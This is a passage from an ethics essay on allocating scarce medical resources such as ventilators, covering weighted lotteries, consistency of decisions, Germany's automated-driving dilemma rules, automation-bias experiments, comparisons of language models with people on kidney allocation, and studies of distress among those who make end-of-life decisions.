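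It is less obvious that fairness requires a lottery. Henning asks in *From Choice to Chance?* whether a rescuer who can reach only one of two castaways, with everything else equal, must give each an equal chance. The rescuer could just pick one. The castaway left behind would have had no stronger claim to be rescued than the other, but whether he lived would have depended on the rescuer's whim.

The philosopher John Broome argued that fairness requires giving everyone with a claim to a scarce good a chance of getting it. A person has a claim, in his sense, when others owe her the good as a matter of fairness, and her claim does not vanish because somebody else's is stronger. A chance of getting the good is a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim, the next best thing to the good itself. If two patients need one kidney, and their chances of survival are 51 and 49 per cent, a rule that always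 favours the first gives the second no chance of getting it, although her claim is almost as strong. Broome therefore proposed a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have proportionately better chances. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies his theory to software that ranks people.

In the 1,000 pairs, a lottery weighted by chance of survival would save about 610 people when the chances are 62 and 60 per cent, only ten fewer than always choosing the stronger patient. When the chances are 80 and 40 per cent, the stronger patient would be chosen two times in three, and about 667 people would survive instead of 800. It is hard to believe that giving the weaker patients a chance justifies 133 more deaths. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that if one person will die without a medicine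 and another will only lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a lottery.

Jain and colleagues accept this objection and recommend a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims receive the good outright, those with very weak claims receive nothing, and a lottery decides among those near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people. They supposed that there was enough job-search help for a quarter of them, and that it should go to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right only about 63 per cent of the time. Allocating half of the places by lottery among the people closest to the cut-off lowered that figure by less than one percentage point.

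Their second argument, which does not depend on Broome, is that software trained on slightly different records may rank the same person above the cut-off one time and below it the next. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model, each on half of the training data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter received help. Those whom only some versions placed there entered a lottery, weighted by the number of versions that had done so. For one type of model, the lottery decided about a third of the places and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When a lottery reduces accuracy so little, the people rejected near the cut-off were probably rejected because of chance differences in the training data, not because their claims were weaker.

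This is a good reason for a hospital to stop treating a score of 62 as better than a score of 60. The Swiss figures do not show that a lottery for ventilators would do as little harm, because the harm would be deaths and would depend on how many patients fall near the cut-off. Jølstad (2023) discusses a more cautious use of lotteries, as tiebreakers that preserve fairness when the main criteria do not favour anyone. How cautious this is depends on how close two patients must be for the hospital to call it a tie.

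Filler and Brown (2005), in *Casting Lots*, object that lotteries often ignore need and merit, and that the decisions people make before the draw are not random. For example, a hospital that draws lots among patients under 70 has already excluded everyone aged 70 or over. They think a lottery can hide both this earlier decision and the fact that officials have avoided a difficult choice. The objection is serious when a lottery replaces a judgement people could have made, but it does not count against drawing lots when the hospital has published who may enter and the remaining patients have equal claims.

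Lotteries also pose a problem for Danaher's argument that delegating tragic choices to machines reduces distress, since a coin feels no distress either. Danaher replies that computers can run large lotteries efficiently, and that people often want delegated decisions to be based on reasons rather than chance. Dividing a budget between hospitals or medical technologies involves many considerations that are not evenly balanced, and software may find patterns in the data that people would miss.

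He is right about budgets, but his reply weakens his other claim, that because tragic choices have no clearly correct answer, nobody should have to take responsibility for them. That claim is most plausible when the options are evenly balanced and a coin would do as well as the software. When the software is useful, some answers are better than others, and people can reasonably ask who chose the weights.

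Before a lottery, a physician may also notice that two patients are not actually tied, because somebody entered B's oxygen reading wrongly or because A has said that he does not want a ventilator. This gives the hospital a reason to have a person look at both patients first, but no reason to let her choose between them once she has confirmed that they are tied.

### Whether inconsistency is a fault

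Suppose two physicians at the same hospital each have to choose between equally matched patients on different nights, and one chooses the younger patient while the other chooses the one who arrived first. Neither has made a mistake, but the patients who were not chosen could complain that they would have lived if a different physician had been on duty.

The loser of a fair lottery could say something similar about the coin toss. So when similar patients have equal claims, different results aren't in themselves a fault. The test is whether the physicians' choices vary as the results of a fair lottery would. Jain and colleagues point out that judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions, but don't consider this inconsistency a good substitute for a deliberate lottery. Social biases can make the bad results fall repeatedly on the same groups.

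A single choice between equal patients would not reveal bias, because either choice is permissible, but a pattern over many choices might. Suppose that in each of 1,000 ties, one patient speaks the physician's language and the other does not. Coin tosses would select the patient who speaks it about 500 times, and would do so 560 times or more in fewer than one in 5,000 sets of 1,000 tosses. If physicians chose that patient 560 times, the hospital would have strong evidence of bias, even though it could not identify any one decision as wrong.

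Consistent software can have the same fault. If it breaks ties by alphabetical order, every hospital that uses it will prefer Adams to Zhou. Jain and colleagues raise another concern about consistency, which is that the same people may lose everywhere when several institutions use the same score. A patient who just misses the cut-off for a scarce treatment at three hospitals will get it at none of them. If she had an even chance at each, she would miss out at all three only one time in eight. In their simulations, where a quarter of claimants could succeed, three or more decision-makers could reduce the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20 per cent if each introduced some chance, at a loss of about 2 per cent of the expected benefit.

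Consistency still matters when claims are unequal. If A has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with treatment and B has a 40 per cent chance, physicians who disagree about which patient to treat are losing lives, and a shared rule would help. A hospital therefore has reason to want its staff to agree on clear cases and leave close ones to chance.

### Settling dilemmas in advance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded in 2017 that engineers could not settle true dilemmas in advance. The transport minister appointed its 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a Catholic bishop. In the eighth of its 20 rules, the commission argued that a decision between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, including how the people involved behave, so it cannot be clearly standardised or programmed in a way that is "ethically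 unquestionable".

The commission's first reason is legal. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account, and a programmer cannot easily turn that judgement into a general rule. This seems right, because excusing a frightened driver who had half a second to react does not permit an engineer, who has months to think, to program the same choice. A rule written in advance therefore needs its own justification, though this argument does not show that none is possible.

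The second reason concerns freedom. The commission imagines a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A human driver could steer over the cliff and die, or continue and risk killing the children. If the car is automated, the programmer has in effect made this choice, and even if it is correct, somebody else has decided about the driver's life.

This is a strong reason to let people decide whether to sacrifice themselves. Similarly, Sartre's student could not sensibly have let a machine choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, because he had to live the life he chose. But a physician choosing between A and B is not giving up her own life, and from B's point of view someone else is making the decision, whether that is a physician or a programmer.

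Designers also cannot leave these cases undecided. A car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still do something, even if it only brakes in its lane, and its engineers can know this in advance. A human driver in the same situation often acts on reflex. A physician choosing between two patients may have an hour and can talk to both families, so there is more human judgement to protect.

The Ethics Commission laid down several general rules for accidents, including that cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission admitted that this rule could go wrong, for example if the damaged property were an oil tanker or a city's power supply, but adopted it because it was feasible and would reduce harm in most cases. That is a sensible defence of an imperfect rule, and someone could defend a rule about choosing between lives in the same way.

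Another rule forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, confirmed in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that this applies even to a choice between a child and an older person. If a car must hit one of two pedestrians, the rule leaves no room for judgement about who they are, so the outcome must depend on chance or on some default such as staying in lane.

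Its members had more trouble deciding whether the number of victims should count. They thought that programming cars to injure fewer people might be justifiable if it reduced the risk to every road user equally, since nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. They compared this to compulsory vaccination, which also harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But they refused to conclude that a car could sacrifice one person to save several. When several people are already in immediate danger, they found it reasonable to save as many as possible, but they could not reach full agreement and asked for further study. The German parliament's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives human life the highest priority and bans weighting by personal characteristics, but it too leaves open whether a car should hit one person rather than five.

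Patients A and B are both already in danger, so the ventilator case is closest to the one on which the commission could not agree. The commission's other principles do not transfer easily. A survival score does not reduce everyone's risk equally, because a person with chronic lung disease can know years beforehand that she would probably be denied the ventilator. Most survival scores also depend on age and physical condition, so a hospital that adopted the commission's ban could not use them. It would have to draw lots even between patients with survival chances of 80 and 40 per cent.

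### Open and hidden trade-offs

Writing a rule for software can force people to notice choices they used to make without thinking. Danaher describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that several American states used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The debate that followed showed that a scoring system cannot generally satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

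A hospital could face the same conflict. Suppose it scores patients as high or low and gives ventilators only to those in the high band. On a ventilator, 80 per cent of high-band patients would survive, compared with 20 per cent of low-band patients. These rates hold for each of two groups of 100 patients, but the first group is healthier and has 75 patients in the high band, while the second has 25.

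| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| High band: patients (would survive) | 75 (60) | 25 (20) |
| Low band: patients (would survive) | 25 (5) | 75 (15) |
| Would survive, but get no ventilator | 5 of 65 (8%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |

The score means the same thing for everybody, yet patients in the second group who could have lived are more than five times as likely to go without a ventilator as those in the first. The hospital could reduce this difference by moving ventilators to low-band patients in the second group, but about four people would die for every one saved.

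Physicians who allocate ventilators one at a time make some compromise between these standards without knowing what it is. Danaher reports Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that using algorithms has the advantage of requiring people to make such trade-offs explicit and precise, so that they can see them, argue about them and take responsibility for them. Danaher accepts that this is possible but does not think it is always good, because it may increase the burden that delegation was supposed to relieve. Designers can instead build a system that combines many considerations without revealing how it weighs them, much as a person might.

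Calabresi and Bobbitt had seen a similar attraction in juries. A jury gives its verdict without stating its reasons, so nobody has to announce that one person's life counted for less. But jurors have at least heard the case, and the public knows how the court chose them, whereas people affected by an opaque score have neither assurance.

Not knowing the reason for a decision may be a kindness to some people but not to others. A nurse may be glad not to know that B would have been given the ventilator if B had been three years younger. B's daughter may or may not want to know. A disabled patient deciding whether to trust the hospital has good reason to ask how much disability counts.

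Opacity is also an unreliable protection. ProPublica's journalists found a pattern in COMPAS, although the program was proprietary, by comparing its scores with what defendants later did. Someone could do the same with a hospital's records, and staff who had been spared the truth would then learn it from a newspaper. It is safer for the hospital to publish the weights and let the nurse and the daughter decide whether to read them.

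## Experiments on how people choose, alone and with machine advice

Reserving tragic choices for people makes sense only if people use some judgement of their own in making them. There are two reasons to doubt that they do. A physician might choose patient A tonight and patient B tomorrow, though nothing about either had changed. And once she has seen a survival score, she might just follow it, which would make her a symbolic decider. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with hypothetical choices about kidneys and military targets.

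### The same choice on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same question up to 20 times. Participants recruited online saw pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. They completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. To make these six harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and reordered their details.

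The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people, after excluding 30 who gave too few. Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and in each at least 99 per cent of answers favoured the same patient. The other three divided people. In one, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependant and had waited seven years. B could work longer hours after the transplant, but was overweight. About 63 per cent of answers favoured A.

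People gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the contested ones. The usual answer is whichever one the person gave more often, so this measure cannot fall below 50 per cent, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent on average. People were therefore far from choosing at random, but on these figures two answers by the same person to the same contested pair would still differ roughly one time in five. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

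(The smaller study, with 19 people, found fewer changes, but only one of its supposedly contested pairs really divided them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, whom Boerstler and colleagues cite, had found that 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.)

Carelessness does not seem to explain the wavering. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones, typically eight seconds instead of six. How close the two patients were in the participant's own eyes mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's answers how much weight she gave to years of life, waiting time and so on, and then scored the patients accordingly. People wavered most when the two scores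 were close, and different answers do little harm in those cases, as with tied patients.

Instability matters more if engineers use people's choices to train software. Boerstler and colleagues built a statistical model from each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair. In the larger study, models built from two of the same person's sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with about 73 per cent for models of two different people. Part of this disagreement comes from the modelling, since even an artificial chooser that always followed one rule produced models that agreed on only 89 per cent. Still, if a hospital trained its software on a physician's choices from a single day, the software would partly copy how she happened to choose that day.

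Inconsistency is easier to correct when people are setting a rule than when they are deciding a single case. If someone gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time and her lapses are independent, deciding on three separate days and going with the majority would produce her usual answer about 95 per cent of the time. A committee drafting an allocation rule has time to meet three times, but a physician with two patients in respiratory failure must decide immediately.

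The participants chose between imaginary patients and spent about eight seconds on each pair. A physician who has met both patients might choose more consistently, or might choose less consistently at the end of a long shift. Consistent choices are also not necessarily good ones. A participant who always passed over the heavier patient would have scored 100 per cent.

### People and language models on the same patients

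*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. The researchers took 14 pairs of kidney patients from an earlier experiment, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and gave the whole set to each model 60 times. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might answer differently.

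About 17 per cent of the human answers favoured the less popular patient in a pair, while the figure ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent across the eight models in this comparison. The gap could come from disagreement between people rather than from individuals changing their minds, since the human figure would also be about 17 per cent if five people in six always favoured A and the sixth always favoured B. Dickerson and colleagues treat the variety of human answers as worth preserving, because it reflects reasonable disagreement that a model with one fixed answer would hide.

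The models' figures come from asking the same system repeatedly, and they suggest that the models were more consistent than the people who faced contested kidney pairs. But the models' test was easier. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one respect, and in the main comparison the models were given them in the same order and wording every time. Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Schröder and colleagues in which minor changes to a prompt substantially altered models' responses, even in models trained to imitate human judgement. Many people write a hospital's records, so a model that is consistent on identical text could still treat two equivalent patients differently because one nurse wrote "lives with two children" and another wrote "has two dependants".

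The models also had some consistent preferences that differed from most people's. When two patients differed only in how many dependants they had, most people favoured the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o made the same choice as most people in that case, but not when the patients' ages and drinking habits also differed. The majority is not necessarily right, but a hospital that installed one of these models would have adopted a rule about families that nobody there had chosen.

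Dickerson and colleagues also let respondents decline to choose, for example by asking for a coin flip. People did this much more readily than the models, which nearly always picked a patient. That is a problem for a hospital that wants to draw lots between evenly matched patients, because the draw happens only if the model reports a tie. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but their indecision still did not match people's. This is hardly a problem with a survival score, because the hospital can decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie.

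It is also unclear why people ask for a coin toss. Someone may think a lottery is fair because the two claims are equal, or she may think A's claim is stronger and ask for a coin toss only to avoid being the person who turned B away.

Grading the reasoning is an alternative if neither consistency nor agreement with the majority makes someone a good chooser. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests language models this way on 1,000 moral scenarios. Specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for marking the models' reasoning, such as whether it identifies a particular consideration or explains how the model weighed two others.

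To check that the marking did not favour one conclusion, the researchers had one group of experts write strong arguments for one option in each of 30 scenarios, and another group write strong arguments for the other option. The two sets earned almost the same average marks, 0.53 and 0.55, while arguments written to be weak, middling or strong earned significantly different marks. Thirty scenarios is a small sample, but the result suggests that people can tell careful from careless reasoning about a dilemma without agreeing on the answer. A hospital could likewise review whether its physicians considered what they should have when making a tragic choice, even where it could not say that they chose the wrong patient.

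The models' marks could not be predicted from their results in mathematics or coding, so a hospital could not assume that a model good at those would reason well about patients. Models also tended to favour some moral theories, doing better with a form of utilitarianism, which looks only at total good, and with Kant's ethics of duty than with others. The marks are for what a model writes, which may have little to do with how it reached its answer, as with the letter to B's daughter.

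### Advice on a question of fact

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. If this bias is strong, putting a physician in charge of the ventilator may change very little. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) looked for it in a simulated drone mission.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, and a symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it disagreed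 in half the rounds regardless of who was right.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, who reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72 per cent of rounds, but after the robot disagreed they were right only 54 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, with 423 Americans online, people reversed their identification in 67 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. Decisions about whether to fire changed about as often as the identifications did. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and little difference whether it looked or talked like a person. When a plain device displayed its verdicts as text, people still reversed 65 per cent of the answers it disputed.

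The robot's agreement also misled participants. When it confirmed an answer and they kept it, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although the robot's opinion was worthless. A hospital that checked only how often its physicians overrode the score would miss this effect, because physicians who agree with a bad score have no reason to override it.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants might have inferred that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That is a little harsh, because nobody told participants whether their answers had been right, and their average confidence was only a little above the middle of the scale. People who think they are guessing should expect even a perfect robot to contradict them in about half the rounds, so deferring to it was not obviously foolish. In a hospital too, sensible people cannot tell a faulty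 adviser from a good one unless they find out how its earlier advice turned out. With ventilators they can find out only in part, since nobody learns whether a patient who went without one would have survived on it.

People who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had initially been more confident (about 66 out of 100) than those who changed theirs (49). A physician who has examined both patients may therefore be less likely to defer to a machine than someone trying to remember a symbol. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that designers could require people to deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or offer the advice only on request. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, so answering first is not enough by itself.

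To make the stakes vivid, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants were more reluctant to abandon the answer "civilian" than the answer "enemy", which suggests that they took the task seriously. But the choice was not tragic, because each photograph had a right answer, and knowing it was enough to decide whether to fire.

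In the ventilator case, only the estimate of each patient's chance of survival resembles this task. The physician ought to follow the score for that estimate if it is more accurate than her own judgment, but she may well follow it even if it is less accurate. Her own contribution has to come from elsewhere, such as catching an error in the records or deciding that other things matter besides survival.

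### Human and machine advisers compared

The drone experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used both kinds of adviser in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

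Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. This is far lower than the rates in the drone experiments, but it includes rounds in which the adviser had agreed with them. If the adviser disagreed about half the time, as random advice would, participants adopted its answer in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

The human analyst changed more answers than the AI when the advisers were well tested, but the AI changed more when they were still in testing. People therefore did not simply defer to machines, and a physician who would defer to a survival score might also defer to a confident senior colleague. Referring a choice to a human committee does not guarantee that anyone on it will think independently.

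Skill at the task made some difference to how often participants changed their answers on an AI's advice. In the five practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. Those who got all five right later changed only 18 per cent of their answers, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single scale, and found that people in the middle were the most likely to defer to it. They estimated the chance that someone would change their answer on an AI's advice at 20 per cent at the bottom of the scale, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to see its limits.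 If that is right, a short introductory course could make a hospital's staff more deferential. But the survey compared different people and did not train anyone, and the differences are modest. The estimate for the top of the scale also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

A follow-up gives more reason to hope that training helps. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice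 was correct. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets would follow it 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well-tested as for one described as still in testing, while the matched members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. A hospital should likewise want a physician to trust a score more after it has been tested on patients like hers.

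Kahn and colleagues think that military education and teaching about AI may explain the results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, correctly identifying 77 per cent of practice aircraft compared with 52 per cent for the public, and adjusting for practice scores may not account for all of that advantage. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before many people had much experience of AI tools. The experiment also did not test another form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning, as a physician might if she stopped checking patients whom the software had not flagged.

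People can also err by rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did this in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make it much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already correct, and people who kept their answer in those rounds had not rejected any advice. If 702 people each faced five easy rounds, and an AI advised them in 45 per cent of these, there would be about 1,580 rounds with AI advice, which is close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

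### Advice on a tragic choice

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) asked people to weigh some people's lives against others', which identifying an aircraft does not require. Its participants had also known their adviser for longer. They were 62 American military cadets who had spent three months in command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a person for 21 of them and a talking robot for the other 41.

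Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options. In one, all the soldiers, about 6 million people, would die and all the civilians would live. In another, all the civilians, about 4 million people, would die and all the soldiers would live. The other three options divided the deaths between the two groups, and 61 per cent of the cadets chose one of these compromises at first.

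The assistant then sent a written recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The proportion was almost the same for the robot (20 of 41 cadets) and the human (10 of 21), although with groups this small the true difference could be about 25 percentage points either way. Next, the assistant recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again. In the end, 16 of the 30 returned to their original answers and 14 ended with different ones.

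No group answered three times without advice, so it is hard to say how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. The kidney experiments suggest that some would. But changes unrelated to the advice should go in both directions, and nearly all the first changes went the way the assistant recommended. Some cadets may also have felt they were supposed to respond to an assistant they had worked with for a whole course.

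It is harder to say whether these cadets did anything wrong than it was for the drone operators, who ended up with false beliefs. The options already showed how many people would die, so the recommendation gave the cadets no new facts and only stressed one of two claims they had already had to weigh. Someone torn between two serious claims may reasonably feel the force of whichever one she has just heard. Even so, a commander whose decision depends on which recommendation arrived last contributes little judgement of her own. The 32 cadets who did not change their decision after the first recommendation are better evidence that people can be advised on a tragic choice and still make it themselves.

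When the cadets explained their answers, they mentioned outcomes, duties to protect people and their personal values, but also trust in their assistant. Trust can be a good reason to believe a survival estimate, but it is a poor reason to give B's daughter for putting one claim above another, because she could fairly ask what the assistant's reason was.

Tossell and colleagues conclude that designers should present competing values side by side and let people reflect on them. For ventilators, this might mean showing the physician each patient's estimated chance of survival and the reasons for choosing each, without recommending either. That seems sensible, but they did not test it, because their cadets received one recommendation at a time.

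### Delegating to feel less responsible

The experiments described so far gave people advice whether or not they wanted it. Danaher's argument for delegation also assumes that handing over a choice makes people feel better about it. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, tested a version of this assumption with a dictator game, in which one person receives $10 and decides how much, if any, to give to another, who has no say. The first person could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment, but this made the experiment take much longer.

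About 35 per cent chose to involve ChatGPT anyway, and they gave the recipient significantly less money. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used it to make it morally easier to keep the money. They also ran a comparison with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate this from the effect of using any software.

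People decided for themselves whether to involve the AI, so those who did may have differed from the rest to begin with. People who generally cared more about others were more likely to use it than people who cared mainly about themselves. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that a considerate person feels guiltier about keeping most of the money, so she has more to gain from sharing the responsibility.

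This supports Danaher's claim that delegating to a machine can relieve people, and some valued the relief enough to give up time for it. The people who felt less responsible also gave less, so the relief can change how people divide money as well as how they feel about it.

A dictator game differs from a tragic choice, however, because it tempts the player to be selfish and most people know roughly what the decent thing to do would be. A physician deciding which of two patients gets a ventilator gains nothing from either choice, so software that relieved her of guilt would not make a selfish choice easier. The person who decides how many ventilators the hospital buys is much more like the player with $10. He can save money by buying fewer, and patients who are refused one will get the decision from the software. If the result holds outside the laboratory, it is a further reason to ask him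 to face the families of patients who went without a ventilator.

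## Surveys and interviews on bearing such choices and on who should decide

In the article *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died in intensive care after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made that decision in the nine American cases, while in the ten French cases the doctors had made it and assumed the parents' consent.

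The American parents often spoke of guilt. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution", although she also thought the decision was right for her son. None of the French parents mentioned guilt. One said she had no regret about the decision to end her son's life because she had not made it.

Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in the decision, but also wished they had not had to choose. Several French parents were relieved that the doctors had decided, while others said the doctors should not have decided alone. Parents in both countries wanted to know what was happening and what the alternatives were.

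### How much of the distress comes from choosing

The interviews cannot show that choosing caused the difference, because the hospitals differed in other ways. American parents saw medical teams change more often, French doctors told parents less about the alternatives, and French parents may have trusted doctors more. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with students at Cornell University. The students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. Julie would certainly die without the ventilator. With it, she had about a 40 per cent chance of dying and a 60 per cent chance of surviving but being unable to walk or speak.

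In the first experiment, one group of students made the decision. A second group read that the doctors had explained both options and then decided to withdraw treatment. A third group read only that the doctors had decided to withdraw it, and was not told the odds if treatment continued. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 9, excluding students who chose to continue treatment.

| | Student chose withdrawal | Doctors chose, after explaining both options | Doctors chose, without explaining the alternative |
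|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Liked having, or not having, to decide | 1.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The students who chose were the most confident that the decision was right, yet they felt worse than those whose doctors had explained both options. So doubt does not explain their extra distress, just as it does not explain why Williams's Agamemnon lies awake.

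The difference is modest, however. Taken at face value, choosing accounts for about 12 per cent of the choosers' distress (0.74 of the 6.35 points they scored above the bottom of the scale). The rest was present even when somebody else decided. If hospital staff are similar, automatic allocation would spare them only a small part of their distress when B dies. Students imagining a baby's death are a poor guide to the exact proportion, but Danaher's argument for delegation depends on some such estimate, and this one offers it little support.

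The relief also disappeared when the doctors did not explain the alternative, and students in that group felt as bad as those who had chosen. At least for families, this counts against Danaher's suggestion that an opaque system may be kinder because it hides the trade-offs. B's daughter may feel worse if the hospital tells her only the result.

In the second experiment the doctors continued treatment, and students who chose for themselves again felt worse on average. This result is harder to interpret because most of the students who chose had withdrawn treatment. They were imagining a certain death, while those whose doctors chose were imagining a baby who might live, and this may explain some of the difference.

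The third experiment tested a way of easing the burden without taking the choice away. Some students read that the doctors saw no option but to withdraw treatment. In this group, choosers felt no worse than non-choosers (6.8 and 6.9). Among students who were not given the doctors' opinion, choosers averaged 7.4 and non-choosers 6.4. Botti and colleagues infer that firm advice makes parents feel less like the cause of the death, and suggest that it could protect their feelings while preserving their right to choose.

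Nearly half of the gap closed because non-choosers felt worse, though, and the rest because choosers felt better. At the bedside, the remedy would also conflict with strict reservation, which requires the decision to be the physician's own. She might feel better if a survival score came with a firm instruction to treat A, but that would be because the decision seemed less hers.

### Relatives who decide for adults

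Adults in intensive care often cannot speak for themselves, and a relative has to help decide whether treatment continues. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, collected 40 studies covering 2,854 such decision-makers, most of whom had faced end-of-life decisions. In the studies that measured distress numerically, at least a third suffered emotionally from making the decisions. The most common complaints were stress, guilt and doubt about having decided correctly, and they typically lasted months and sometimes years.

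Nine of the 40 studies also reported that a few people had benefited, usually because they had supported the patient or felt satisfied with what they had done. Those who made the decisions often said that knowing what the patient would have wanted made it easier to bear.

In some of the studies, Wendler and Rid could not separate the effect of deciding from grief or from uncertainty about the patient's chances. A few others compared relatives who had decided with relatives who had only been bereaved. *The trauma of surrogacy* (2011), a post about the review on the palliative care blog Pallimed, reports that these comparisons gave mixed results, but that the better ones suggested more post-traumatic stress among those who had decided. People who had never wanted the role seemed to suffer especially. That supports asking for volunteers if a hospital wants physicians to make tragic choices.

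The physician writing for Pallimed doubts that all of this suffering should count as harm, because grief is part of loving someone. But medical technology and a strong belief in patients' autonomy created the burden of deciding fairly recently, and doctors could relieve some of it by saying plainly that a patient is dying and recommending what to do. This approach is close to the third Cornell experiment, and it would return to doctors a burden that they had passed to families.

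*Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit* describes a review by Bibas and colleagues of 13 randomised trials of ways to help relatives decide, such as ethics consultations and advice from palliative care teams. Up to five of the trials measured depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and their pooled results showed no clear improvement. So few trials could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, anyone who proposes to keep people in charge and support them better cannot assume that the support will work.

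*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, another systematic review, found that relatives mispredicted patients' wishes about end-of-life treatment in a third of cases. Software that predicts patients' wishes might do better. The review also raises the question of whether relying on relatives has benefits that don't depend on their accuracy, and the same question applies to reserving tragic choices for humans. The satisfaction some relatives described suggests that relying on them does, but it came from having done something for a person they loved. A physician choosing between two strangers has less reason to expect it.

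For the same reason, Wendler and Rid's figure of a third can't be taken as an estimate for physicians. A physician deciding who gets a ventilator has not lost a member of her family, but she has to choose one patient over another, and she may have to do it again the next night. The studies make it very plausible that tragic choices weigh heavily on the people who make them, as both Danaher and defenders of the weight argument assume. Defenders can add that these people sometimes also feel they have done right by the patient. The studies don't show whether a machine could take the weight away.

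### Whether a machine would lift the weight

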